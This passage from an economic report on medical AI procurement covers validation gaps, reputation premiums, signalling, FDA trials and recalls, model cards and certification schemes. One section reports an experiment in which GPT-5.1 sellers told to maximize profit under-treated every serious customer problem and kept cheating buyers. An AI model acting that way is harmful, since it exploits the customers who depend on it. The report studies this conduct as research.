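These numbers may make the hospitals look better than they are, because the hospitals were reporting on their own conduct. The survey did not cover how good the tests were or whether a bad result had ever stopped a purchase. It also covered testing only of predictive AI, although the most common use of AI in hospitals by 2025 was the ambient scribe, which 73% of them had.

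Hospitals that test their models tend to be wealthier and part of larger organizations. Chang and colleagues found that 76% of hospitals in multi-hospital systems had tested all or most of their models for accuracy in 2024, compared with 41% of independent hospitals. The gap had grown from 22 percentage points to 35 in a year. Fierce Healthcare's *Not enough hospitals are testing their predictive AI models for accuracy, bias* reports that Nong and colleagues found testing was more common at hospitals with higher profit margins and at those that had built their own models. Yet hospitals that buy models have more need to test them, because a hospital that built a model already knows a good deal about it. Nong told the University of Minnesota that hospitals with fewer resources buy products "off the shelf", which may not suit their patients.

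According to *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration*, a systematic review, most hospitals lack the infrastructure and trained people to oversee AI continuously. This partly explains why they struggle to see whether a product works. But a small hospital would have trouble even with a generous budget, because it has too few patients. Suppose it wants to measure a tool's sensitivity to within ten percentage points, with 95% confidence. If the true sensitivity is about 80%, it needs roughly 60 patients who have the condition. At a prevalence of 2%, it must follow about 3,000 patients to find them. A rural hospital with 25 beds, half of them full, and an average stay of four days admits about 1,100 patients a year. The test would take more than two and a half years, and the vendor might have replaced the model by then.

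The Health Sector Coordinating Council seems to accept this limit. It recommends extensive validation for large organizations, but only baseline requirements and a minimum set of questions for small and rural ones. Asking questions takes little work, but a hospital that relies on them has to take the vendor's word for many of the answers.

### Whether small hospitals can follow large ones

Small hospitals may not need to test products themselves if large systems can do the testing and everyone else can buy what passes. Richwine and colleagues' data give this idea some support, since about 71% of US hospitals already belong to a system, where one central team can test for many hospitals. Vendors also have good reason to fear failing a test at a system with dozens of hospitals. And a severe failure matters even to hospitals with different patients. If a tool misses most cases at five large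 hospitals, a small one should be wary of it.

Smaller differences are harder to carry over from one hospital to another. If a tool scores 0.85 at one hospital and 0.72 at another in the same study, a third hospital can't easily predict what score it will get. A rural hospital is also likely to have fewer very sick patients than the teaching hospitals that do much of the published testing, so a larger share of the tool's alarms there may be false.

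Hospitals that follow others' lead also need to see the results. Patel and colleagues searched for studies published between January 2018 and August 2025, and two of the seven Epic tools they covered had only one outside study each. Hospitals have little incentive to publish, because the one that runs a test pays for it and the others can read the results for free. Without outside funding or obligation, we should expect fewer published tests than hospitals collectively need.

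A small hospital that can't find results may copy other hospitals' purchases, but the first buyers are not the most careful ones. Everson and colleagues compared early users, which already had generative AI in 2024, with hospitals that planned to start within a year. Hospitals that did all three checks on their predictive models were 12 percentage points less likely to be early users than hospitals that did only one. Hospitals that got predictive AI from their record-system vendor were 22 points more likely to be early users than those that used only other sources. These are correlations, and a hospital might test carefully and still buy early, but they suggest that early purchases reflect what the record-system vendor offers more than what the hospital has learned about the product.

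Hospitals can also learn from each other's mistakes. In August 2026 the patient safety organization ECRI opened its reporting network to errors involving AI (Taylor, 2026, *ECRI expands reporting network to AI errors*). This should work well for mistakes that someone notices, such as a wrong drug in an AI scribe's note. But if a risk predictor never flags a patient who is getting worse, staff may have no reason to suspect the software, and nobody will file a report.

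## When reputation makes reliability pay

A vendor whose failures nobody reports can skimp on testing and keep the savings. If buyers might learn of the failures, the vendor has to weigh those savings against the business it could lose. Klein and Leffler (1981), in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, worked out when the threat of losing customers is enough to make a seller keep its promises. In their model, the seller cares only about money, and a cheated buyer cannot go to court and can only take its business elsewhere.

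They also assumed that when a seller cheats one customer, all the others hear about it before they next buy. Even then, sellers will cheat if competition has pushed the price down to the cost of making a good product. Honest sellers make no profit at that price, so a seller that cheats profits from one round of sales and gives up no future profit. Customers who understand this will pay only for the lowest quality they can check for themselves, so nobody sells anything better.

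The solution is for buyers to pay more than a good product costs to make. Klein and Leffler compare this extra profit, the quality premium, to "protection money" because the seller would lose it by cheating. Price competition, which hospitals usually welcome, can therefore weaken a vendor's reason to be reliable. If Epic's built-in scribe forces independent vendors to sell at cost, a good reputation will be worth less to them.

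Shapiro (1983), in *Premiums for High Quality Products as Returns to Reputations*, also found that good products must sell above cost, and added that the premium repays sellers for building a reputation. An earlier version, *Premiums for High Quality Products as Rents to Reputation* (1980), explains why new firms don't rush into the market to earn the premium. Buyers don't yet know that a newcomer's product is good, so the newcomer must first sell it at the price of a poor one. The scribe vendor that gave McLeod Health a 90-day pilot without usage fees was making this kind of investment.

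### How large the premium must be

Suppose a reliable vendor earns a premium of m dollars a year. Validating its product properly costs c dollars a year, which pays for tests on new patients and fresh tests after each update. If the vendor skips this work, it saves c, but buyers find out that year with probability q. If they do, the vendor loses the whole premium from the next year on.

The vendor also values future money less than present money. Let δ be the value today of a dollar due next year, given interest and the chance that the firm closes before then. With interest at 10% and a one-in-three chance of closing within the year, δ is about 0.6.

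If the vendor keeps its good name, the premiums it will earn from next year onwards are worth this much today:

δm + δ²m + δ³m + … = δm/(1 − δ)

By skipping a year's validation, the vendor gains c for certain and loses this sum with probability q. Reliability therefore pays if

q × δm/(1 − δ) ≥ c

or, rearranged,

m ≥ c(1 − δ)/(δq).

The same condition applies to a vendor that plans to skip validation every year. Until it is caught, it faces the same choice each year, so if skipping once is unprofitable, skipping every year is too. Shapiro derives an equivalent formula for products whose true quality buyers only sometimes notice.

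The table shows the annual premium that would make staying reliable worthwhile for a vendor that could save $2 million a year by cutting validation.

| | Buyers would find out in one year out of two (q = 0.5) | Buyers would find out in one year out of 20 (q = 0.05) |
|---|---|---|
| Established vendor (δ = 0.9) | $0.44 million | $4.4 million |
| Start-up (δ = 0.6) | $2.7 million | $27 million |

The smallest figure might describe a large company selling an ambient scribe, since clinicians would probably soon notice a bad scribe. If the company has 100 hospital customers, each needs to pay only about $4,400 a year above cost to keep the company honest.

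If the same company also sold a risk predictor or a breast-screening device, whose errors are much harder to see, it would need a premium ten times as large for that product, or $44,000 from each hospital. A start-up with a similar product would need about $270,000 from each hospital. Klein and Leffler point out that the necessary premium can exceed what the better quality is worth to buyers. In that case reputation cannot sustain the good product, and patients have to rely on the law or the founders' conscience.

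The values of q and δ are illustrative, since nobody has measured them for medical AI. With these values, the start-up with hidden errors needs 60 times the premium of the established scribe vendor, whatever validation costs. Under the formula, if hospitals double the chance of catching a bad product by testing products and publishing the results, they halve the premium they need to pay for a good one.

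### When customers stay, or leave late

The calculation assumes that a vendor loses its whole premium if it is exposed. It could lose less, since hospitals may well put up with a disappointing result if replacing the product would be expensive. If the vendor loses only a fifth of its premium, the premium must be five times as large, or $2.2 million for the established scribe vendor and $22 million for the established vendor of a product with hidden errors.

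Klein and Leffler thought that a company with many products would have more to lose from selling a bad one, if customers who received it then bought less of everything else. That probably doesn't happen to vendors of record systems. A hospital unhappy with Epic's sepsis tool can switch off the alarm, but it is unlikely to replace the system that holds all its patient records.

Contracts also delay the punishment for skipping validation. Suppose customers can't leave until three years after the vendor skips it, instead of one. Then δ³ replaces δ in the denominator, as in Shapiro's treatment of buyers who are slow to notice poor quality. The premium for the established scribe vendor rises only from $0.44 million to $0.55 million. For the start-up with hidden errors, it rises from $27 million to $74 million, because the start-up may not be around in three years to suffer the loss. These figures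 are too low, since a vendor has little reason to start validating again once its customers have found out but can't yet leave.

A reliable vendor can still be blamed for a failure. Suppose hospitals wrongly turn against a reliable product in one year out of 50. Cutting validation then raises an established vendor's annual risk of losing their trust from 2% to 5%, and a good reputation is worth less because the vendor may lose it even if its product is reliable. The premium needed for a product with hidden errors roughly doubles, from $4.4 million to $8.7 million. Hospitals therefore weaken vendors' incentive to be reliable when they blame the whole industry for one company's scandal.

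### Growth, endings and minimum standards

Start-ups that expect to grow have more reason to be reliable. Klein and Leffler note that a seller who expects more customers later needs a smaller premium now, because cheating also puts those future sales at risk. If the start-up with hidden errors expects its premium to grow by 30% a year, the initial premium it needs falls from $27 million to about $11 million.

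But fast growth also helps a dishonest vendor. Klein and Leffler expect reputation to fail where a dishonest seller can greatly expand its output at little extra cost. Their extreme example is money, which costs almost nothing to print. Software also costs almost nothing to copy, so a vendor with an undeserved good name could sign up many hospitals before any of them found out. Pilots and technical integration slow most vendors down, but they are less of an obstacle to a record-system company, which can offer a new tool to hospitals that already run its software.

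Reputation also stops keeping a seller reliable if everyone knows when the relationship will end. In the last year the seller has no later sales to lose, so buyers expect poor quality and won't pay extra. The seller then has no future premium to protect in the year before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier year. Klein and Leffler add that a price premium can still keep quality up if nobody knows the final date. A hospital that tells its scribe vendor it will move to Epic's product in two years should therefore check the notes more closely, although the vendor may still care about its reputation with other hospitals.

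Founders who plan to sell their company still benefit from a good reputation, because an acquirer pays for the profits it expects. They have a reason to cut validation only if the acquirer, like the hospitals, can't tell.

Minimum standards can lower the premium, because they limit how much a vendor can save by cheating. If a regulator required $1.5 million of the $2 million validation programme, the vendor could save only the remaining $0.5 million, and every figure in the table would fall by three-quarters. Shapiro makes this case for standards but accepts that they keep some cheaper products from buyers who would have wanted them. FDA clearance lowers the premium only to the extent that it requires testing a vendor would be tempted to skip.

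A large enough premium makes reliability possible but doesn't guarantee it. Rasmusen (1989), in *Product Quality with Information Dissemination and Switching Costs*, points out that low quality is always a stable outcome as well. If hospitals expect every product to be poor, they will pay only what a poor product is worth, and no vendor gains by making a better one. Shapiro (1982), in *Consumer Information, Product Quality, and Seller Reputation*, adds that reputation works imperfectly even when buyers' expectations turn out to be right, because it rewards good quality only after a delay.

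*Reputation and Product Quality* (Rogerson, 1983) offers a more hopeful model, in which better firms end up with more customers even though customers judge a product imperfectly after using it. Fewer of these firms' customers leave dissatisfied, and word of mouth brings in others. A reliable vendor could gain customers this way even if no rival had a scandal. But this requires users of the worse product to be dissatisfied more often, and a hospital won't be dissatisfied about missed cases it never discovers.

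### What happened when people traded

Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Matthias Sutter tested reputation in an artificial market. They put 936 students into groups of four sellers and four customers, who traded for 16 rounds and earned an average of about 14 euros. In every round each customer had a problem that was equally likely to be minor or serious, and only the seller could tell which. A cheap treatment cost the seller 2 points and solved only minor problems. An expensive one cost 6 points and solved both kinds. A customer gained 10 points if the treatment worked and paid the seller's price either way. Anyone who stayed out of the market got 1.6 points.

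Sellers could cheat by under-treating a serious problem, over-treating a minor one, or charging for the expensive treatment after giving the cheap one. The researchers tested every combination of four features, making 16 versions of the market. Under liability, sellers had to solve the problem. Under verifiability, they had to charge for the treatment they had given. With reputation, customers could recognise sellers from earlier rounds but could not see how those sellers had treated anyone else. With competition, customers could choose among all four sellers after seeing their prices.

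These are the results without competition, when the market had one of the other features or none.

| | None | Reputation | Verifiability | Liability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customers who chose to trade | 45% | 63% | 50% | 82% |
| Serious problems under-treated | 53% | 56% | 60% | Impossible |
| Overcharging after cheap treatment | 88% | 62% | Impossible | 75% |
| Share of possible gains achieved | 18% | 27% | 16% | 84% |

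Reputation made customers more willing to buy and sellers more honest about the bill, but it did not make sellers treat serious problems any better. Customers earned an average of 0.75 points a round, less than half what they would have earned by staying out of the market. Dulleck and Kerschbamer suggest that the chance to build a reputation may have made customers too trusting.

Liability worked far better, but the experimenters enforced it perfectly by removing the option to under-treat, which no court or contract can do. Competition lowered the average price from 7.1 points to 5.4 and brought in more customers, but with no other safeguard the market achieved only 13% of the possible gains. Adding reputation raised this to 14%.

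The researchers' explanation for the weak effect of reputation fits the formula. They compare their results with experiments by Huck, Lünser and Tyran, in which customers could always detect cheating and reputation had a large effect. In the researchers' own market, a customer with a minor problem got well even if the seller gave everybody the cheap treatment, so he learned nothing about how the seller would treat a serious one. Customers also knew only their own history, and everyone knew that trading would stop after round 16.

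Customers did respond to the failures they could see. In the markets without liability, they traded again in 57% of cases after a treatment that worked, but in only 32% after under-treatment. Some sellers also behaved better than a purely selfish seller would. With no safeguards, 27% gave the appropriate treatment in all 16 rounds. Klein and Leffler's model leaves out such sellers, so a hospital that happens to find a vendor like this needs a smaller premium than their formula gives.

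### The same market with language models

Erlei and Meub (2026), in *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries*, repeated the experiment with copies of GPT-5.1, an OpenAI language model, as buyers and sellers to learn how such markets would work if people let software trade for them. In some markets the researchers gave the sellers no goal. In others they told the sellers to maximize their own profit, to care only about fairness between themselves and the customer, or to maximize the two sides' combined gains. They ran 15 markets of 16 rounds for each version, always with competition.

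The table compares these markets with the students' competitive markets. None of the markets had verifiability or liability. Each cell shows the rate without reputation, then the rate with it.

| Sellers | Serious problems under-treated | Minor problems over-treated |
|---|---|---|
| Students | 73% → 64% | 8% → 10% |
| GPT-5.1, no stated goal | 99.8% → 87% | 0% → 0% |
| GPT-5.1, own profit | 100% → 100% | 0% → 0% |
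| GPT-5.1, fairness | 2% → 5% | 26% → 25% |
| GPT-5.1, combined gains | 6% → 3% | 9% → 32% |

Reputation reduced under-treatment by sellers with no stated goal, and their customers' total earnings rose from 103 points to 184. But it had no such effect on sellers told to maximize their own profit. Their customers' earnings fell from 160 points to 55, although those customers could have had 102 by staying out of the market. The software buyers paid attention mainly to price and kept going back to sellers who cheated them. A vendor facing such buyers would lose little by being unreliable, even if its failures were easy to see.

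The sellers' instructions mattered much more than reputation. Profit-seeking sellers under-treated every serious problem, while fair-minded sellers under-treated hardly any. GPT-5.1 played every part and followed a short prompt, so the results are better evidence of how that model interprets a goal than of how companies behave.

Among sellers who wanted to maximize combined gains, reputation cut under-treatment slightly but more than tripled over-treatment. Over-treatment by the students also rose, from 5% to 12%, when customers could recognise sellers in markets with verifiability but no competition. But with verifiability, reputation reduced over-treatment by the fair-minded GPT-5.1 sellers from 39% to 30%.

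One possible reason for the increases is that over-treatment is safer for a seller's reputation, though neither experiment tested this. An under-treated customer knows that the treatment failed, while an over-treated one gets well and has no obvious complaint. Medical AI vendors may be similarly tempted to set their devices to flag too much, because a missed cancer can ruin a device's reputation, while a needless biopsy often looks like caution.

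### How far the experiments apply to hospitals

In some ways reputation should work better for medical AI than it did in the laboratory. A student seller could treat one customer well and cheat the next, but a vendor usually supplies much the same software to every hospital, so a problem found at one hospital is a warning to the others. Vendors also rarely know which sale will be their last.

In other ways hospitals are in a worse position than the students. The students learned after every round whether the treatment had worked, and they could stop buying at no cost. A hospital may get no such feedback and may be bound by its contract for years. The student customers also paid for their own treatment and bore the consequences. Dulleck and Kerschbamer note that insurers usually pay for real health care, so patients worry less about over-treatment, and that over-treatment seems to be a bigger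 problem there than under-treatment.

With so many differences, we can't use the percentages to estimate how often medical AI vendors will cut corners. Reputation did much more to keep sellers honest when customers could see every failure, as in Huck, Lünser and Tyran's markets. That contrast is more likely to carry over to medical AI, because the formula predicts it too.

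## Which signs of quality tell a buyer something

A start-up with a reliable product may run out of money before it earns a reputation. It can try to prove its quality sooner by doing something buyers can see, such as running a trial or obtaining a certificate. In *Job Market Signaling* (1973), Michael Spence worked out when buyers can infer quality from such an act. It must be so much harder or more expensive for bad sellers than for good ones that only the good ones find it worthwhile.

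Spence's example was education. Suppose workers are worth either 1 or 2 to an employer, who can't tell them apart. Getting y units of education costs a less productive worker y, but costs a more productive one only y/2 because they find studying easier. Employers pay 2 to anyone with enough education and 1 to everyone else, so qualifying raises any worker's pay by 1. If employers require 1.5 units, qualifying costs a less productive worker 1.5 and a more productive one 0.75, so only the more productive workers qualify. Any requirement between 1 and 2 has the same effect, even though the education in this example makes nobody better at the job.

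A trial costs a vendor about the same whether its product is good or poor. The trial can still meet Spence's condition, because a poor product is more likely to fail. If passing brings an extra $5 million in profit, a vendor with a poor product is less likely to earn it and so expects to gain less from running the trial.

| | Good product | Poor product |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of passing | 90% | 20% |
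| Expected result of a $3 million trial | Gain of $1.5 million | Loss of $2 million |
| Expected result of a $0.2 million study | Gain of $4.3 million | Gain of $0.8 million |

Only the vendor with the good product would pay for the expensive trial, but both vendors would pay for the cheap study, such as a test on old patient records. A pass in the cheap study still helps a buyer who knows that the vendor ran it only once. If half of all products are good, 82% of those that pass on a single attempt are good. But a vendor that can hide failures and try again will get a pass for a poor product after five attempts on average, for a total of $1 million. Buyers then learn nothing from a favourable study, because every product can have one.

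### Clearance, and how many devices have been tested

FDA clearance shows that the agency has reviewed a device, which isn't true of most AI scribes. But it can't help a hospital choose between rival devices, because all of them have it. Proving equivalence to an existing device may also cost little more for a mediocre product than for an excellent one.

Abulibdeh and colleagues looked for stronger evidence on the 1,357 AI devices that the FDA had authorized by December 5, 2025. They found registered trials for 34 of them. Twelve of the 34 had results on the public trial registry, and 12 had a peer-reviewed publication. Three had a trial that evaluated patient outcomes.

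That last number depends on a strict definition. Abulibdeh and colleagues classified each trial by its primary endpoint, the main result it was designed to measure. They counted deaths, serious events such as strokes, quality of life, daily functioning, symptoms and hospital admissions as patient outcomes, but not diagnostic accuracy or faster work. By this standard, 28 of the 34 trials measured accuracy or some other stand-in for patient benefit, and three measured the process of care.

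*Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) found a reported clinical performance study for 505 of 903 devices authorized by August 2024, so many of the other 1,354 devices have had some kind of test. For a device that marks broken bones, a good accuracy study may be most of what a hospital needs, since a trial large enough to detect a difference in deaths would be impractical. Accuracy is less reassuring for a device that finds abnormalities that would never have harmed the patient.

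The count of three is probably also too low. Abulibdeh and colleagues found the trial registrations through links in the FDA's public summaries, some of which they could not open in full. A summary dates from the device's clearance, so the method could easily miss a trial that began afterwards. Vendors may also have run tests they never made public. But even if the search missed 30 trials of patient outcomes, such trials would cover less than 3% of the devices.

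Companies sponsored 32 of the 34 trials. A signal works only if the vendor pays for it, so company sponsorship isn't a defect in itself. The greater danger is that vendors hide failures. Registration makes this harder because outsiders can see that a trial exists and ask what happened to it. Abulibdeh and colleagues want developers to register every evaluation of patient-facing AI in advance. They also propose a study of at least 500 patients around the time of clearance and a trial of at least 2,000 afterwards. About three-quarters of the trials they found had fewer than 500 participants.

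A large trial is a weaker signal of quality for software than for a drug, because the vendor may have replaced the tested version by the time the trial ends. A vendor deciding whether to spend $3 million on a trial has to guess whether the results will still be a useful signal to buyers, and also whether hospitals will pay more for a product with good evidence.

### Do validated devices have fewer recalls?

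If clinical validation is a sign of quality, validated devices should have fewer problems after they go on sale, and recalls are one way to check. In a recall, a company withdraws or corrects a product that breaks the FDA's rules, often because of a defect.

*Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) matched 950 cleared AI devices to the FDA's recall records in November 2024. Companies had recalled 60 of the devices (6.3%), some several times, for a total of 182 recall events. Forty-three percent of these events came within a year of clearance, about double the rate for all 510(k) devices. Errors in diagnosis or measurement caused 109 of the 182 events.

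Lee and colleagues then compared the odds of recall (the number of devices recalled divided by the number not recalled), adjusting for medical specialty and for whether clearance came before 2020. The odds were 2.8 times as high for devices with no reported validation (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.7) and 5.9 times as high for devices from publicly traded companies (2.4 to 14.6). Those companies made 53% of the devices but had 92% of the recall events.

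Judged by recall counts, having some reported validation seemed to matter more than the type. Recalled devices with no reported validation averaged 3.4 recalls each. Those tested only on past records averaged 1.9, and those tested on patients followed forward in time, a more expensive kind of study, averaged 2.0.

Lee and colleagues acknowledge that they relied on public reports of validation, left out software fixes that companies had not labelled as recalls, and had little follow-up for devices cleared after 2022. They also did not adjust for sales, which matters a great deal for the result about public companies. Suppose a device has a fault that each hospital using it has a 5% chance of noticing in a year. The chance that at least one hospital notices it that year is 23% if five hospitals use the device and 92% if 50 do. Large companies probably sell to more hospitals, so we should expect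 them to have more recalls even if their devices are just as good.

They may also report more faults. Chen, Teng and colleagues (2025), in *Regulatory Insights From 27 Years of Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning–Enabled Medical Device Recalls*, explain that companies normally start recalls themselves and the FDA rarely orders one. A company with a large compliance department may find and recall faults that a small one would miss or quietly patch. Lee and colleagues suggest that pressure from investors to launch quickly might explain the difference, but their data cannot separate that explanation from the other two.

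Ren and colleagues studied a similar group of devices and adjusted for more device characteristics. The last column of the table gives their estimates for a typical device, which they defined as a North American radiology product that combines software with hardware and has no reported safety problems.

| Clinical performance study | Devices | Recalled | Estimated risk of recall within a year |
|---|---|---|---|
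| Reported | 505 | 13 (2.6%) | 3.7% |
| None | 218 | 17 (7.8%) | 4.9% |
| Information missing | 180 | 13 (7.2%) | 5.4% |

Before adjustment, devices without a study were three times as likely to be recalled, much as Lee and colleagues found. After adjustment, Ren and colleagues estimate that missing information about a study raises the rate of recall by a factor of 1.39, but the 95% credible interval runs from 0.84 to 3.52, so there may be no difference. They still describe missing information as a risk factor because they required only an 80% probability that the effect was real. However, their statistical method pulls weak estimates towards zero effect, so it may understate a true difference.

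Hardware explains part of the change. Devices that combined software with hardware had a recall rate 4.45 times that of standalone software (1.92 to 10.66). Lee and colleagues did not adjust for hardware, and Ren and colleagues did not adjust for whether the company was publicly traded, so each study left out the strongest factor found in the other.

A hospital can reasonably take a reported clinical study as a mildly good sign, but it should be more careful about treating a recall as a bad one. If hospitals avoid every vendor that has recalled a product, they penalize vendors for looking for faults and admitting them.

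### Model cards and the cost of candour

A vendor can also describe its product's quality directly in a model card, a short document that covers the model's purpose, its training and test data, how well it performed and where it is likely to fail. A hospital could use one to check whether the patients in the training data resembled its own.

In theory, vendors might publish such information voluntarily. The economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each explained why in 1981. Suppose three tools catch 90%, 70% and 50% of cases, and their vendors can prove it for free. If all three stay silent, buyers assume the average, 70%, so the best vendor gains by publishing. Buyers then assume 60% for the other two, so the second vendor publishes too. The worst vendor gains nothing by publishing, but buyers can infer from its silence that its tool catches only 50%.

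Voluntary disclosure tells buyers something about quality only if vendors can prove what they say, publishing does them no harm, and buyers are suspicious of silence. Papakonstantinou and colleagues give reasons to doubt the first two for AI. Nobody verifies a voluntary model card, so a candid one earns limited trust. It can also expose the vendor, because a risk that a company documented but did not fix may hurt it more than one it never acknowledged. A competitor that says little avoids this risk. This reverses Spence's condition, since an honest card harms a good vendor more than a vague one harms a bad vendor.

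In *Disclosure or Marketing?*, Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues (2026) looked at what vendors disclose when a buyer asks. They studied a questionnaire of 23 open-ended questions that the GovAI Coalition, a group of US state and local governments, asks companies selling AI to public agencies. They scored 39 completed questionnaires and interviewed nine people from vendors and ten from the public sector.

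Vendors explained well what their products were for, but were much worse at explaining how well they worked. Twenty-one of the 39 questionnaires gave no performance results, though 18 of those 21 mentioned a measure such as accuracy. Others gave a number that no reader could interpret, such as "90% response accuracy based on internal testing". None of the reported tests used a public dataset. When asked about performance, one vendor reported a 70 to 90 percent reduction in report-writing time, which is useful to know but doesn't show whether the reports are right.

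The interviews help explain these answers. The coalition publishes many of the questionnaires in a searchable registry, and some vendors treated them as advertising. One wanted to "maximize the eyeballs" on its product. Vendors also feared that competitors would get their answers through public records requests, and one said of its methods, "that's our edge". Others could not answer because they had built their products on another company's model and knew little about how that company had trained it.

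Hospitals may get better answers than city governments, because a private hospital can sign a confidentiality agreement and ask for test results that the vendor would never post online. But most of the vendors' reasons for answering vaguely would also apply to a hospital's questionnaire, especially their wish to make a sale. Kuehnert and colleagues still find the questionnaires useful for starting a conversation, and one vendor told them that sharing more had brought it better opportunities. They advise the coalition not to certify products based on the answers alone.

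### The end of compulsory model cards in health records

Since January 2025, US rules have required this kind of disclosure from companies that supply predictive tools as part of federally certified health record software. These companies must give users 31 facts about each tool. Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) lists among them who developed and funded the tool, what data it learned from, how the developer validated it, and its known risks. Certified software supports care at more than 96% of US hospitals, according to Healthcare Finance News' *HHS finalizes interoperability, algorithm transparency final rule*.

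That requirement ends on December 28, 2026, under a final rule published on October 28 by the Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), which runs the certification programme. The rule also ends developers' duty to apply risk management to these tools. Covington's *HHS Proposes Changes to the Health IT Certification Program* (2026) describes ONC's original proposal to scrap 34 of the programme's 60 criteria. The final rule scrapped only 14 but still removed the model card requirement.

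ONC argued that clinicians rarely opened the model cards during care, that compliance discouraged investment, and that algorithm safety was a matter for the FDA and federal rules against discrimination. ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026) also predicts that lower barriers to certification will bring in more competitors and give providers more choice.

Most people who commented on the model cards opposed removing them. As Nonalgorithmic reports, some pointed out that the cards' real readers were the hospital teams that buy and oversee software. This is a good objection, because a purchasing committee can use a description of the training data even if a nurse responding to an alarm at night cannot. ONC's appeal to the FDA is also weak for the many decision-support tools the FDA does not review.

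How much hospitals will lose is less clear. Vendors wrote the cards themselves, and their answers may have been as vague as those that Kuehnert and colleagues found. But a fixed list of questions made blank answers obvious and gave hospitals something to compare with the tool's later performance. A hospital can still demand the same 31 facts in its contract, and a warranty there could make the vendor pay for a false answer. Large health systems can more easily insist on this than small hospitals, which were also the least likely to test products themselves.

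### Ratings and references from customers

Other customers' opinions are cheaper to gather than trial results. KLAS Research, a US company, interviews people who use health care software and publishes scores for the vendors. Ratings of an ambient scribe can meet Spence's condition. Clinicians have to correct the scribe's notes every day, so a vendor whose notes are full of mistakes will find it expensive to keep hundreds of them happy.

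User ratings work less well for products whose mistakes are hidden. Ward staff get annoyed when a risk predictor raises too many alarms, but they may not notice when it misses a patient. If the vendor makes the tool less sensitive, its ratings may go up even as it becomes more dangerous. The same could happen with an image-reading device.

References that the vendor chooses tell a buyer even less. A company that has satisfied only ten of its 100 customers can still supply three glowing testimonials. A hospital learns more by choosing which customers to contact, or by asking to speak to one that recently cancelled.

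### The case for certificates

An independent certifier could judge vendors' claims so that each hospital doesn't have to. Papakonstantinou and colleagues argue for certifying AI in general this way. They want certifiers to evaluate systems in use, produce results that buyers can compare, and keep checking after the sale. Vendors would earn higher levels of certification with stronger evidence that people benefit from their product, as the LEED scheme gives buildings one of four grades for environmental performance.

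Papakonstantinou and colleagues mainly criticise existing schemes for certifying that a company has the right committees, policies and risk assessments, instead of certifying outcomes. They compared ten schemes and other instruments, including the European Union's AI Act and the ISO/IEC 42001 management standard. They found that none required evidence that a system benefits the people it serves, so a company could satisfy several of them and still sell a useless product.

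Papakonstantinou and colleagues consider three objections to certification. The first is that companies may lack the means to measure outcomes, but the researchers reply that leading AI developers already keep test results, monitoring logs and incident records that a certifier could use. The second is that law may be a more legitimate way to control AI, but it moves slowly, and certificates can help buyers in the meantime. The third and most practical objection is that buyers may go on choosing by price, convenience or brand. In response, the researchers propose building certification into procurement rules and insurance pricing. They point to SOC 2, a voluntary audit of data security that became close to compulsory once large customers refused to buy without it.

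The first reply is less convincing for medicine. The lowest level of the proposed certificate would be based on documents that many responsible companies already produce, and a careless company could probably produce them too. A hospital would learn much more from the higher levels, but hardly any medical AI vendors have the evidence to reach them. A certificate would also have to list where the product had worked, because the accuracy of Epic's tools varies so much between hospitals.

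### Certificates for hospitals, and the NHS criteria

The most prominent US scheme in health care certifies the buyer. In June 2025 the Joint Commission, which sets standards for hospitals and accredits them, announced a partnership with the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), a nonprofit founded by clinicians, and promised guidance, tools and a new certificate (Joint Commission, 2025). The two organizations published voluntary guidance that September, and the Joint Commission launched its certificate in Responsible Use of AI in Healthcare in 2026.

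Fierce Healthcare's *Joint Commission launches voluntary AI certification program for healthcare organizations* reports that the certificate covers governance, data management, risk and bias reduction, monitoring, and transparency and training. The law firm Hooper Lundy & Bookman points out that it does not evaluate individual AI products. Hackensack Meridian Health (2026), a New Jersey health system, announced in July that it was the first to earn the certificate.

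A hospital therefore can't use this certificate to choose between two sepsis tools. The certificate could still help indirectly: if certified hospitals really do monitor their software, a vendor that sells to them is more likely to be caught cutting corners, and so needs a smaller quality premium to stay honest. But hospitals earn the certificate by having a monitoring process, which may seldom find anything.

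England's National Health Service (NHS) assesses the product using its Digital Technology Assessment Criteria, which cover clinical safety, data protection, technical security, compatibility with other systems, and ease of use. For clinical safety, the vendor must identify how its product could harm patients and show how it has reduced those risks. This should be harder for the vendor of an unreliable product than for the vendor of a reliable one, provided that the reviewer has the expertise to challenge the documents. The criteria do not require proof that patients do better, so they too are mostly about process.

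### Who pays the certifier

A certificate may tell a buyer less when the vendor pays for it, because the certifier has a reason to be lenient with a customer that may go elsewhere if it fails. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), by the economist Esther Duflo and colleagues, describes an experiment on this problem with industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat. Ordinarily, each plant chose and paid the auditor who measured its pollution. For a random half of the plants, the researchers assigned the auditors, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the legal limit, and the plants went on to pollute less. Because the researchers changed several things at once, we can't attribute these results to the change in payment alone.

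The NHS arrangement avoids the conflict, since the NHS organization that buys the product also judges the vendor's answers. But many buyers may repeat the same work, some with little expertise. The Joint Commission charges the hospitals it assesses, which gives it some reason to keep them content. It also has competition, as Healthcare Innovation's *The Joint Commission, CHAI Partner on AI Best Practices, Certification* (2025) mentions a rival accreditation for health care AI from an organization called URAC. Competition can reward rigorous certifiers if buyers can tell which ones are rigorous, but otherwise it can reward those that are easy to please.

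Papakonstantinou and colleagues want certifiers to have no conflict of interest with the AI industry, which would be difficult if vendors paid them directly. They also warn that the industry could capture a certifier, and call for public-interest governance and regular checks on whether different certifiers reach the same verdicts. The risk of capture is relevant to CHAI, whose early members included Microsoft and Google. These companies have an interest in rules that suit their own products, though a scheme without their knowledge of AI might be worse informed.

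Certification rules could benefit large vendors even if nobody has manipulated them. If a certificate costs $500,000 in fees and paperwork, a company the size of Microsoft can easily afford it, while a start-up with an excellent product may not be able to. How hard the certificate is to afford then depends on the vendor's size instead of its quality, so a hospital mainly learns from it that the vendor is big.

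## Does proof of benefit bring sales?

A vendor that pays for an expensive trial gets its money back only if a good result brings customers, higher prices or investment. The second premise, that buyers reward products that work, implies that it will. Hospitals seldom publish what they buy or why, so most of the evidence comes from start-up funding, insurance claims and the histories of a few products.

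### What investors reward

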